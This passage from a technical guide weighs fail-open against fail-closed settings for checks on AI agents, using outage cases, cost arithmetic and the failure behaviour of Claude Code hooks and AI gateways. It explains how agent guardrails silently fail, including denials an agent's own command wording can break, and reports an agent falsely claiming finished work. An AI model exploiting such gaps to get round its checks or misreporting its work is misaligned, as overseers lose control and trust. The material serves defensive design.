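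With a fail-closed expiry, revoked permissions keep working for the first part of an outage, and legitimate work stops for the rest. If the outage lasts *O* and the expiry time is *E*, then, ignoring the few seconds between polls, a revoked permission stays live for up to min(*O*, *E*) and legitimate work stops for max(0, *O* − *E*). These always add up to *O*. In the two-hour outage, a 30-minute expiry means half an hour of exposure and an hour and a half of stopped refunds, while a four-hour expiry means two hours of exposure and no stoppage. The best expiry time depends on how much damage a revoked agent could do in an hour compared with the harm from an hour without refunds.

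The clock should start at the last successful poll, even if that poll found nothing new. If it started when the policy last changed, a policy unchanged for a month would expire while the source was working normally.

A single expiry time for the whole policy is also cruder than necessary. Claude Code applies most saved settings immediately but withholds some until the server confirms them. For example, it withholds a saved network proxy address because that address could redirect the request that checks whether it is still current. It also doesn't let a saved plugin list switch off a built-in guard before confirmation. The shop could similarly keep applying old prohibitions but let old permissions for large refunds expire quickly.

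Some of PayPal's internal platforms act for employees by using signed tokens (digital credentials, unrelated to the tokens that models process). The control service can verify a token without contacting the service that issued it, and each token expires no later than the employee's sign-in. AISIX relies more on people, as API7 recommends alerting operators when the configuration is old but keeping the gateway in service.

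### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Local copies of policy data help when the source is unreachable, but they help less when it sends bad data, because the same harmful update can reach every copy through the process that keeps them current. This happened at Google Cloud, which had a copy of its policy data in every region. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

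Service Control checks that each request to Google's programming interfaces is authorized and within the customer's usage quota. On May 29, engineers added a quota check and released it region by region. The gradual release didn't reveal a fault in the code because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and there were no such policies yet.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds. The new code couldn't handle a blank field, so Service Control crashed in every region and crashed again each time it restarted.

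Engineers were working on the incident within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. They had built an off switch for the new check. The switch was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and fully in place within 40. Smaller regions recovered first, but the large us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many restarting copies of Service Control read the same database table at once that they overloaded it. Google's public status page was also affected, and the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began.

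Requests failed closed, apparently because error handling was missing rather than by design. According to BTW Media, customers' existing servers and data streams largely kept running, but the interfaces for inspecting, changing or recovering them were widely impaired.

Google promised to split Service Control into modules that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. It also promised to roll out policy data in steps, with time to detect problems, and to put new code behind switches that are off by default. Restarting programs would wait for random, increasing intervals before retrying, so that they don't all query the database at once.

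The report doesn't specify whether the promise to fail open covers authorization as well as quotas. Skipping a quota check for an hour gives some customers extra capacity, but skipping authorization could expose private data. Separate modules at least let engineers decide for each check whether it should fail open.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its bot detector, a machine-learning model, gives each request a score that customers can use to block automated visitors. The model reads a file listing the request traits, called features, that it considers. A database query regenerates this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to all its machines.

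Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, after which the query returned duplicate rows. The detector normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded its software's limit of 200.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one. The new proxy crashed on the oversized file and returned server errors for all traffic that depended on the bot detector. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots blocked many real visitors. Customers on the old proxy whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing.

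The old proxy turned a missing verdict into a normal-looking score, so whether it failed open or closed depended on each customer's rules. If it had given every request the score of an obvious human, the same rules would have let all the bots in.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence. At 13:05 they moved two internal services to an older version of the proxy, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were working on restoring an earlier file. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had a correct one in place worldwide at 14:30, and all services were back to normal at 17:06. A good file had been available to restore, but the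 proxies could not return to it automatically.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, identified a gap in how the company released changes. New software went first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, and the system could reverse a bad release automatically, but configuration went to the whole network within seconds. The plan also identified two points at which a sensible default would have let traffic through, one when the software read the file and the other when the proxy called the bot detector.

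By then the same weakness had caused another outage. On December 5, Cloudflare instantly deployed a configuration change while protecting customers from a newly found vulnerability in React, a popular web framework. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of its web traffic, according to Cloudflare (2025). Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) quotes the company's promise that if a file is corrupt or out of range, its software will log the error and either return to a known-good state or pass traffic without scoring it, instead of dropping requests.

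In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that the work was complete. Its systems now use the last-known-good configuration where possible, which it calls "fail stale". Where no such copy exists, each system fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. A new tool called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them if something goes wrong. If the November file appeared again, machines would reject it and keep the old one, or let traffic through if they had no old one. Cloudflare expects that the rollout would stop before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic.

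### Limits of staged rollout

Staged rollout also delays revocations. If a change takes 20 minutes to reach the last machines, a compromised agent may keep its permissions on those machines for that long. Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to change the whole network almost instantly, but stopping a compromised agent may be one of those cases. A designer could keep a fast channel for one narrow kind of change, such as adding an agent's name to a block list, and use staged rollout for everything else. The fast channel would still need strict validation, since a malformed block list could crash every machine at once.

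Neither staged rollout nor a last-known-good copy reliably catches a policy that is valid but wrong. Suppose someone at the shop types a refund limit of 20,000 euros instead of 200. The policy loads without an error and becomes the new last-known-good version. Monitoring may record fewer errors, because the enforcement point refuses fewer refunds.

People have to catch such mistakes by examining what the policy would do. PayPal's administrators can test a draft spending rule against current usage before they enable it, and the company doesn't let anyone approve their own change. The shop could run last week's refund requests, with the facts recorded at the time, through both the old and new policies. Someone could then review every verdict that changed from "deny" to "allow". This comparison would miss the error too if last week's requests included no refund above 200 euros, so the shop would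 need to add some invented large refunds.

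## Choosing fail-open or fail-closed for each check

Some requests will reach an enforcement point that can't get a decision on them, however carefully a company distributes its policy. Whether to let those requests through depends on how much harm would come from allowing a bad request or blocking a good one.

### Comparing the two costs

Suppose a check is down. Let *p* be the share of incoming requests that violate the policy, *H* the average harm when one of them goes ahead, and *B* the loss from blocking a legitimate request. A fail-open check lets every request through, with an average loss of *pH* per request, while a fail-closed check blocks every request, with an average loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Failing closed leads to a smaller loss when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

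If *H* is 1,000 dollars and *B* is 5 cents, the break-even share is 0.05 / 1,000.05, or about 1 in 20,000. For an outage that affects 100,000 requests, the costs are roughly these:

| Share of violating requests | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |

For a check on the politeness of replies, *H* might be only 50 cents. The break-even share is then 1 in 11, so the check should fail open unless more than 1 in 11 of the model's replies are rude.

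This comparison doesn't depend on the check's normal accuracy, since a check that is down catches nothing. Accuracy matters when estimating *p* from the check's own log. If the check catches a share *s* of violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of legitimate requests, it flags a share *r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all requests, so *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). Suppose it flags 0.2 percent of requests, or 1 in 500, catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.15 percent of legitimate requests. Then *p* is about 1 in 1,800. If the false-alarm rate is actually 0.19 percent, *p* falls to about 1 in 9,000, so the estimate is sensitive to small errors in *f*.

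*H* should include only harm that no other working check would prevent. *B* is often smaller than it looks, because a customer who can try again in an hour still gets the refund. But *B* grows as an outage continues and people give up. If a company couldn't survive a particular violation, it shouldn't average that loss over millions of harmless requests.

### Attackers change the numbers

Companies usually measure *p* when the check is working, but it can be much higher during an outage. Suppose *p* is normally 1 in 100,000, which favors failing open. If attackers notice the outage and send 50 more violating requests among the next 100,000, failing open costs about 51,000 dollars, ten times as much as failing closed.

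Attackers can also cause the outage. MITRE's *CWE-636*, the entry on failing open in a public catalog of software weaknesses, gives the example of a network switch, which keeps a table of which machine is on which connection. If an attacker floods the table with fake addresses until it overflows, some switches send all traffic to every connection, including the attacker's. An attacker may also find it easier to break a check on an AI system than to fool it, for example by sending a message so long that the classifier exceeds its time limit.

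When a check fails closed, though, anyone who can break it can stop the service. If the shop's agent handles 10,000 requests an hour, each worth 5 cents, an attacker who keeps the check down costs the shop 500 dollars an hour. An hour of downtime costs the shop less than a single 1,000-dollar violation, but a hospital or a payment network would lose far more per hour.

A designer can reduce both risks by treating one failed request differently from a general outage. If the classifier fails on only one message, the enforcement point can block just that message. MITRE suggests something similar for the switch, which could limit the table entries for each connection so that other connections keep working.

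### Revoked certificates in web browsers

Web browsers used to have a check that failed when an attacker wanted it to. A secure website presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. If someone steals the key, the certificate authority that issued the certificate can revoke it. A revoked certificate still looks valid, so browsers asked the authority about its status each time they connected, mostly through a protocol called OCSP.

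Accepting the certificate when no answer arrives is called soft-fail, and rejecting it is called hard-fail. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) why every browser chose soft-fail. Queries sometimes fail without an attack. For example, hotel Wi-Fi often requires a login on a secure page while blocking all other sites, including the authority's. Under hard-fail, an attacker who took down one authority's query service would also take down many websites.

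But to exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because an attacker in that position can usually block the status query too, and a soft-fail browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

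Let *a* be the share of connections under attack and *g* the share of ordinary connections on which the query fails by accident. If attackers always block the query, then by Bayes' rule the share of attacks among unanswered queries is *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*g*). If *a* is one in a million and *g* is 1 percent, this share is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the overall rate. If a missed attack costs 1,000 dollars and refusing an ordinary connection costs 5 cents, failing closed costs less at this higher rate, although failing open would cost less at the overall rate.

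Kirk Hall defended soft-fail in a 2017 discussion among browser makers and certificate authorities, proposing that browsers turn revocation queries back on. Even if 10 percent went unanswered, he argued, users would benefit from seeing "revoked" in the other 90 percent. Markham (2017) replied for Mozilla in *Certificate lifetimes* with the seat-belt comparison. Hall's figure is right for accidental failures, but it is of little use for judging attacks if the attacker chooses which queries fail.

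Langley accepted that soft-fail is useful when the attacker can't block the query. Someone who emails a victim a malicious program signed with a stolen key doesn't normally control the victim's network, so a query about the signature will probably get through. A post on ImperialViolet (2014) also describes a critic's argument that a browser could download a revocation list while it is safe and use the list later when it is under attack. This only works if the browser downloads the list after the revocation and before the attack.

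Chrome's replacement relied on the same idea but followed a regular schedule. By 2014 Chrome no longer made the queries by default in most cases, and Google instead sent browsers a daily list of important revocations through Chrome's update system. An attacker can block a query in a moment, but to defeat the list they have to block every update from the time of revocation. The list was too small to cover large numbers of revocations. Hall had helped propose such a list in 2011.

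Langley expected a fuller solution to come from certificates that last only days, or from a marker on the certificate that requires the website to supply a recent signed statement of the certificate's status. The website can fetch that statement in advance, so a short outage at the certificate authority doesn't interrupt service, and the browser can safely reject a marked certificate that comes without a statement. A revoked certificate can still work for a few days, until the last good statement expires. The signed facts that an agent could attach to a tool call would make failing closed less disruptive in the same way.

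### What a fail-closed check does to uptime

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a model available 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 43 of them. If a fail-closed check with the same availability stands in front of the model, requests succeed only when both work. If their failures are independent, that happens 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8 percent of the time, so downtime rises to about 86 minutes a month. A fail-open check keeps downtime at about 43 minutes, but the model runs unchecked for about 43 minutes a month.

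When checks fail closed, each component a service depends on adds to its downtime. The kettle refund needed the model, the input classifier, the decision point, the order database and the output scan. If each is available 99.9 percent of the time and all the checks fail closed, the refund service is down for about 3.6 hours a month. The risk of losing a verdict also grows with the number of tool calls. If one verdict in 1,000 is lost at random, an agent that makes 20 tool calls has about a 2 percent chance of losing at least one.

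Time limits add to these failures because a verdict that arrives too late counts as missing. Langley reported in 2012 that successful certificate queries took a median of about 300 milliseconds but a mean of nearly a second. If the times followed a lognormal distribution (a common model for delays) with that median and a mean of one second, a one-second limit would have discarded about 22 percent of the answers, and a three-second limit about 7 percent.

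To keep 99.9 percent availability, a check needs a time limit long enough for at least 999 of every 1,000 verdicts to arrive. Vendors often publish the 99th-percentile response time. A limit set there discards one verdict in 100, ten times as many as the target allows. On a fail-open check, the time limit is also a security setting, because shortening it to make the service feel faster lets more requests through unchecked.

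Replicas greatly reduce downtime if they fail independently. Two copies of a check that is up 99.9 percent of the time are both down only one-millionth of the time, or 2.6 seconds a month, so the service is down for barely longer than the model's own 43 minutes. If 10 percent of failures hit both copies at once, because they share a software bug or a bad policy file, both are down for about 4.4 minutes a month, a hundred times longer. Google's regional copies of Service Control shared such a weakness in June 2025.

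A fail-closed service can lose less time when the model and its check fail together. If they run on the same servers and always go down at the same time, the service loses only 43 minutes a month, because there is nothing to check while the model is down. But a backup copy of the check is useless if it fails whenever the first one does.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

Using a second AI company's model as the backup for a check does not guarantee independent failures. On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the largest providers had problems at the same time. Anthropic's status posts, copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), show an incident that affected three Claude models for 2 hours and 57 minutes, about as much downtime as a 99.9 percent uptime target allows in four months. Grok, the chatbot from xAI (also called SpaceXAI), was down for three and a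 half hours, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

A routing error at OpenAI kept some users out of ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex, from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, and a second period of errors followed. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure issue and that SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing center. No public information confirmed a common cause.

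Two links between the outages are plausible. SpaceXAI apologized to its "compute partners", and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* (2026) notes that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center. Some people on X also suggested that users moved to OpenAI when Claude and Grok stopped working, which would have added to OpenAI's load. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day.

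It is risky to assume that providers fail independently. If they did, and each were down 0.5 percent of the time, a rough calculation puts all three down together for about 4 seconds a year. On 3 September their problems overlapped for at least 34 minutes. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because many requests still succeeded, and one event can't prove that the failures were linked. Still, a company whose content check ran on Claude with an OpenAI model as backup could have lost both.

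In its catalog *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency NIST recommends using diverse technologies to protect against failures that hit identical parts together, but warns that diversity adds complexity and can lead to mistakes. Two models used for an AI check may come from different companies but run in the same provider's data centers, so the designer has to find out whose data centers they use. A small classifier on in-house machines might be less accurate than either model, but it would fail for different reasons.

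### PayPal's choices

For each component of PayPal's gateway, Sasidharan and colleagues had to decide what happens to a request if that component breaks. They specify what happens for eight failures.

| What fails | What happens | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| The control service is unavailable | The gateway rejects the request | Fail-closed |
| The access policy produces an error | The gateway denies the request | Fail-closed |
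| The spending policy produces an error | The gateway denies the request if the policy is in force, and only logs the error in shadow mode | Fail-closed once in force |
| A data-protection check can't finish | The gateway doesn't send the request to the model provider | Fail-closed |
| The model list or policy is invalid at startup | The process refuses to start | Fail-closed |
| A policy update fails to load | The gateway keeps the last good version | Last-known-good policy |
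| The metrics service is unavailable | Traffic continues | Fail-open |
| The user disconnects during a reply | The gateway still writes a usage record | No verdict involved |

(In shadow mode, a check runs on real traffic and the system logs its verdicts without acting on them.)

The engineers make access and data-protection checks fail closed because a rule that silently stops applying during an outage can't be relied on, and a leaked card number is expensive and can't be recalled. They let telemetry, the collection of measurements and logs, fail open because its failure should never stop traffic and a gap in the statistics does little harm. They send the metrics service a copy of each message, so no request waits for it.

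Failing closed is harder to justify for the spending row, because a few unmetered requests cost little and an error in a widely used policy could block thousands of developers. PayPal limits that risk by introducing new budgets in shadow mode. But failing closed makes sense against an agent stuck in a loop, which could run up a large bill during an outage.

Letting telemetry fail open can also lose usage records that the company needs for billing and for investigating abuse. PayPal's first system queued these records in memory and silently lost some when the queue filled up or a user disconnected. The engineers moved the records to the proxy's access log, which gets an entry for every request, even while the control service is down.

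Failing closed did not make the gateway slow or unreliable in the benchmark that produced the 4-millisecond median and 11-millisecond 99th percentile. Doubling the load to about 2,260 requests a second left the delays almost unchanged, and no request failed. However, the benchmark used an artificial model service that always took 110 milliseconds. All the simulated users also shared one login, so the control service could verify it from memory. The benchmark covered logins, model selection, credentials and the rewriting of requests, but not the processing of replies. It also did not test a learned detector that reads every prompt, or a gateway close to its capacity.

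PayPal also reports 99.999 percent availability, equivalent to 26 seconds of downtime in a month. This is a historical figure based on the company's internal "availability to business" measure, not a commitment, so it can't simply be combined with a model's 99.9 percent in the multiplication above. It does suggest that a fail-closed control service need not cause much downtime if a company invests in it. PayPal runs the gateway in several regions and starts a full set of new control-service replicas before it stops the old ones, so a small team with one server shouldn't expect the same result.

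### What standards and law ask

Under NIST's "Fail in Known State" control, an organization specifies which failures and components are covered, what state the system should enter, and what information it should preserve. A fail-open check can therefore satisfy the control if the organization deliberately chose that state. A second control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures*, covers procedures for when critical components lose contact with each other. These include alerting operators and telling them what to do next, which may include taking no action.

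Rules for particular products can be stricter. Some US security configuration rules listed on ATO Pathways require intrusion-prevention systems to fail closed and routers to stop forwarding traffic after certain failures. Another requires an automation product to switch to a backup if its logging fails, so telemetry isn't always optional.

MITRE's catalog is the most critical of failing open. Its entry covers any design that handles an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. Read strictly, that includes almost every fail-open security check, since blocking the request is nearly always an option. MITRE attributes the weakness to a wish to "fail functional" and save on support costs, and notes that administrators may believe a restriction still applies when it doesn't.

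Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) describes an AI agent program that failed open by letting a user install an untrusted plugin after the plugin's security scan had failed. Cybersecurity Help rated the risk as low.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a widely used list of the top ten web application risks, added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to the list in 2025. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) says the category covers software that fails to prevent an unusual situation, doesn't notice it, or responds badly to it. Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, based on the release candidate, counts 24 kinds of weakness in the category, and MITRE includes failing open among them.

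In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers may achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". The systems must also resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how they behave. The article doesn't specify whether checks should fail open or closed, and "fail-safe" could mean either. Because the article covers both faults and attacks, though, a developer would have trouble justifying a check that any outsider can switch off by overloading it.

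These duties don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 December 2027 (National Law Review), and to high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 (CMS). The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk.

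### Sorting the checks

A designer can settle most checks without precise values for *p*, *H* and *B* by taking the questions in this order:

1. **Can anyone undo the harm?** Consider the worst request that this check alone would stop. If the damage is serious and permanent, the check should fail closed.
2. **Can an attacker cause the failure or notice it?** If so, the ordinary rate of violations is irrelevant. The check should fail closed unless the harm is small or later checks contain it.
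3. **What does stopping cost?** For the remaining checks, compare a rough break-even share with the rate of violations, and let the check fail open if violations are rarer.

For the shop's agent, the answers might look like this:

| Check | Harm from a missed violation | Could an attacker cause the failure? | Cost of stopping | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rules | Money that is hard to recover | Yes, by overloading the order database | Refunds wait | Closed |
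| Scan for other customers' data | A disclosure that nobody can undo | Yes, perhaps by prompting very long replies | Replies wait | Closed |
| Hijacking classifier | Limited by the two checks above | Yes, with very long messages | The whole service stops | Open in a general outage, closed for a single message it can't process |
| Politeness of replies | An apology repairs it | Possibly, but with little to gain | Replies wait | Open |

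Whether the hijacking classifier should fail open or closed depends on the two checks above it. If someone later changes the refund rules to fail open, or gives the agent a tool that neither check covers, they need to reconsider the classifier's setting.

Sometimes the answers to the first and third questions conflict. If a crisis-line chatbot stops replying mid-conversation, the silence could do permanent harm, and so could an unchecked reply. Neither failing open nor failing closed is acceptable there, so the operator has to run independent replicas of the check and plan a fallback for when they all fail.

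## Finding out what a product does when its check fails

A designer may want a check to fail closed, but the product that runs it has its own default, which can vary with the kind of failure. For example, the same product may block an action when a check times out and allow it when the check crashes. Claude Code is a useful case because Anthropic documents most kinds of failure separately.

### Hooks and exit codes

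A hook is a program that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in a session, called an event. The `PreToolUse` event comes just before a tool call, so a hook there can act as a tool-call gate. Suppose the shop's developers use Claude Code and want to keep it from accessing the live order database. They write a `PreToolUse` hook that reads each shell command and refuses any that mention the database.

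Claude Code gets the verdict from the script's exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends. According to Anthropic, 0 means the hook succeeded and 2 means the action must stop. A script can also exit with 0 and print a decision such as "deny" in JSON, a text format for structured data. Any exit code other than 0 or 2 normally counts as a "non-blocking error", and the action goes ahead.

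This is easy to get wrong because 1 is the usual code for failure on Unix systems. If a developer ends the script with `exit 1` to refuse a command, the script runs with no apparent problem but doesn't block the command. A script that crashes usually exits with 1 too.

A failed hook neither approves nor denies the action, so Claude Code applies its ordinary permission rules, which may deny the call or require the developer's approval. If the shop also has a permission rule against the database command, a crashed hook does little harm. But if a developer has switched off permission prompts, the hook may have been the last check.

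Hooks can also be web services, to which Claude Code sends a description of the tool call. The table covers both kinds of `PreToolUse` hook. "Goes ahead" means the call continues to the permission rules. The last column applies if someone has set the `onFailure` option to `"block"`.

| What the hook does | By default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with 0 and gives no decision | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
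| Exits with 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exits with another code and prints no valid JSON | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Exits with another code but prints valid JSON | The JSON decides | Blocked |
| Can't start, for example because the script is missing | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Exceeds its time limit | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Is a web service that is unreachable or returns an error status | Goes ahead | Blocked |
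| Exits with 0 but prints broken JSON | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Exits with 0 and prints ordinary text | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

By convention, a web service usually refuses a request with status 403, "Forbidden". As the web-service row shows, Claude Code treats that status as an error in the hook, so by default the refused command runs. To deny the call, the service has to return a success status and put the denial in the body of its reply.

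The last row is a problem even with `onFailure` set. If the script correctly prints a "deny" in JSON but the developer's shell prints a welcome message first, Claude Code treats the whole output as ordinary text. That doesn't count as a failure, and the denial has no effect.

A missing script can also block a command by accident. Python exits with code 2 when it can't open a script, and Claude Code treats that code as a refusal. In Anthropic's example with Node, which runs JavaScript, a missing script lets the command through. The same typing mistake could therefore have opposite results in the two languages.

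Most hooks time out after 600 seconds by default, so a hook that hangs can delay a tool call for ten minutes and then let it through. Anthropic sets the default at 30 seconds for hooks that check a user's prompt, because a stuck one stalls the whole session. After a timeout, the prompt still reaches the model.

### What `onFailure` doesn't cover

Anthropic (2026) added the `onFailure: "block"` setting for command and web-service hooks on 8 October 2026. The setting requires Claude Code 2.1.295 or later, so a company that relies on it has to know which version each developer runs.

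The option has no effect on hooks that run in the background, since Claude Code doesn't wait for their results. It also has no effect on hooks that run when Claude is about to stop working. Blocking at that point sends Claude back to work, and Claude can't repair a hook that won't run, so the session could get stuck in a loop.

A third kind of hook calls a tool on an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a shared protocol. Anthropic provides `onFailure` only for command and web-service hooks. If the MCP server is disconnected or its tool returns an error, the action goes ahead. A designer who needs a fail-closed check should therefore use a command or web-service hook.

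Whether a hook can block an action, and what happens if the hook fails, also depend on the event that triggers it. A hook on `PostToolUse` runs after the tool has finished, so it can't prevent the action even when it works. A few events fail closed by default. For example, if a hook that checks a change of model times out, Claude Code blocks the change.

One exception occurs on Windows, where Claude Code prefers to run hooks in Git Bash, a command shell that comes with Git for Windows. On a computer without Git Bash, a failed command hook on `PreToolUse` can block the call even if nobody has set `onFailure`. If the developer later installs Git for Windows for some other reason, the same hook starts to fail open. Setting `onFailure` explicitly avoids this change.

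### Callbacks in the Agent SDK

Developers using the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents into other software, can write hooks as functions inside an application. These functions, called callbacks, fail differently from scripts.

If a `PreToolUse` callback crashes, Claude Code sends the application a warning and lets the tool call continue to the permission rules. If the callback times out, Claude Code blocks the call. It also blocks a prompt when the callback checking that prompt times out. Anthropic's reason is that the callback may be acting as "a policy gate that must not fail open".

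That argument applies equally to a callback that crashes, which still fails open by default. Since 3 November 2026, developers have been able to set `onFailure` for callbacks too. If the installed version of Claude Code doesn't support the option, the session doesn't start, so developers don't wrongly assume that the protection is on.

The option works only if the callback lets its errors reach Claude Code. Many programmers write code that catches an error, logs it and returns an empty result. Claude Code treats an empty result, `{}`, as no decision, so the call continues. A callback that returns nothing at all, however, counts as a failure.

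### Eleven hooks that never ran

Mercer's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?* describes a session in which eleven `PreToolUse` hooks missed a total of 6,865 invocations. Mercer takes the figures from issue 81458 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository. Each time, the session recorded exit code 127, which conventionally means that the shell couldn't find or start the command, and the tool call went ahead.

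The cause was a space in the name of a folder. The configuration gave the path to each script without quotation marks, roughly like this:

`$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR/.claude/hooks/guard.sh`

If the project is in `/home/ana/shop tools`, the shell splits the path at the space and tries to run a program called `/home/ana/shop`. No such program exists, so the check never starts. The script itself can be correct, and it will work when a developer tests it by hand with the path quoted.

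The menu that lists a session's hooks doesn't reveal the problem either, because it shows the configured hooks, whether or not they run. Claude Code puts an error notice in the transcript, but in a long unattended session there may be nobody to read it.

Mercer is a pen name for a team at Aident, a company that sells tool connections for agents, and the count comes from one issue. The mechanism is better supported, because Anthropic warns that a policy hook with a mistyped path never runs and advises watching for the error notice the first time.

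Mercer's main fix is to add an empty list of arguments to the hook's configuration. Claude Code then starts the script directly, without a shell to split the path. Mercer also suggests a small wrapper script that checks for any helper programs the hook needs and exits with code 2 if one is missing. The wrapper can't help if it doesn't start, but `onFailure` covers that case. With that option set, Claude Code would have blocked the first of the 6,865 calls, and the developer would probably have found the fault within minutes.

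Line endings, like paths, can stop a hook from starting. *PreToolUseがfailed with non-blocking status code 127になったときにやったこと*, a Japanese developer's post, describes a hook that suddenly began returning status code 127 although its file and permissions were in order. The file had Windows line endings, which the Linux system couldn't handle. The developer spent about an hour without finding the cause, then temporarily removed the hook.

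### The same faults in Cursor

In reports about Cursor, another coding agent, some failed checks let an action through and others blocked it. *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user's bug report, describes a hook that tried to deny a command but returned malformed JSON. Cursor ran the command without notifying the user.

The command itself could cause the malformed reply. A hook may quote the command in its explanation, for example "Blocked: git push". If the command contains quotation marks and the hook doesn't escape them, the reply won't be valid JSON. The agent writes the command, so the agent's wording can determine whether the denial takes effect. An attacker who influences the agent could exploit this.

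The developer lezli01 had the opposite problem. On Windows, Cursor's command-line agent imported hooks written for Claude Code, prepared them for one command shell and ran them in another. Every hook crashed, and here a crash blocked the tool call. The agent could read files but not change them. It still claimed to have done the work and exited with a success code, and lezli01 took two days to find the cause.

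Failing closed prevented any unchecked action in that case, but the failure was just as hard to notice. A product can block actions when its check fails without reporting the failure, so blocking and reporting are separate questions for a buyer.

### What vendors mean by "fail"

The same questions apply to gateways, but their documentation takes more care to read because vendors use "fail" in two senses. TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway, explains that if input validation fails, the gateway cancels the request to the model. Here the check has worked and found a violation. For a check that times out or whose provider is down, TrueFoundry uses the term "guardrail error". ("Guardrail" is the usual product name for a check.)

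LiteLLM, another gateway, has a logging mode, a form of shadow mode, in which an input scan "fails" if it breaks or if its verdict would have blocked the request. A setting, off by default, controls whether LiteLLM still scans the model's response after such a failure. A team using this mode to test an output check should find out whether its results leave out requests whose input scan failed.

Customers can also easily mistake a setting that controls what happens when content violates a rule for one that controls what happens when the check fails. In Cloudflare's AI Gateway, customers choose whether to flag, ignore or block each category of harmful content. The model that assigns the categories runs on another Cloudflare service, Workers AI. If that service is down, the model assigns no category, so a customer who has chosen "block" for violent content still doesn't know what happens to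 the request.

Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* is most specific about delays. In this beta product, a second model called the evaluator judges each message. The gateway makes up to two attempts and allows 15 seconds for each. All the blocking guardrails run at once, and then a guardrail that rewrites text may run. The input and output checks can each take up to a minute.

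Databricks customers can name a backup model for when the evaluator returns a server error or receives too many requests. They also need to keep track of who owns the evaluator, since the guardrail call fails if that person loses access to the underlying model. A sysdesign-wiki summary of a Databricks post describes the company's guardrails as fail-closed, so a crashed classifier stops the request. Because this account is secondhand, a buyer should ask Databricks to confirm that the current version works this way, including when the classifier times out.

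### Comparing defaults

Other vendors are more explicit about what happens when a check fails. *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails* (Lin, 2026) describes separate failure settings for input and output in AISIX, API7's gateway. Penserai documents Acteon, a gateway that can use a language model to judge an agent's actions. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* covers a plugin that sends an agent's messages to Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' scanning service.

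| Product | If the check returns an error | If the check times out | Input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, script or web-service hook before a tool call | Goes ahead unless `onFailure` is `"block"` | Goes ahead unless `onFailure` is `"block"` | Prompt checks have the same default, and checks on a tool's result come too late to stop the tool |
| Agent SDK, callback before a tool call | Goes ahead unless `onFailure` is `"block"` | Blocked | A timeout also blocks a prompt, but not the result of a tool that has already run |
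| TrueFoundry | Blocked under "Enforce", otherwise goes ahead | Same as for an error | The same three strategies cover both |
| AISIX, remote checks | The operator chooses | The operator chooses | Separate settings |
| Prisma AIRS plugin | Blocked by default | Blocked by default | Covers messages in both directions |
| Acteon | Blocked by default | Blocked by default | The check applies to actions |

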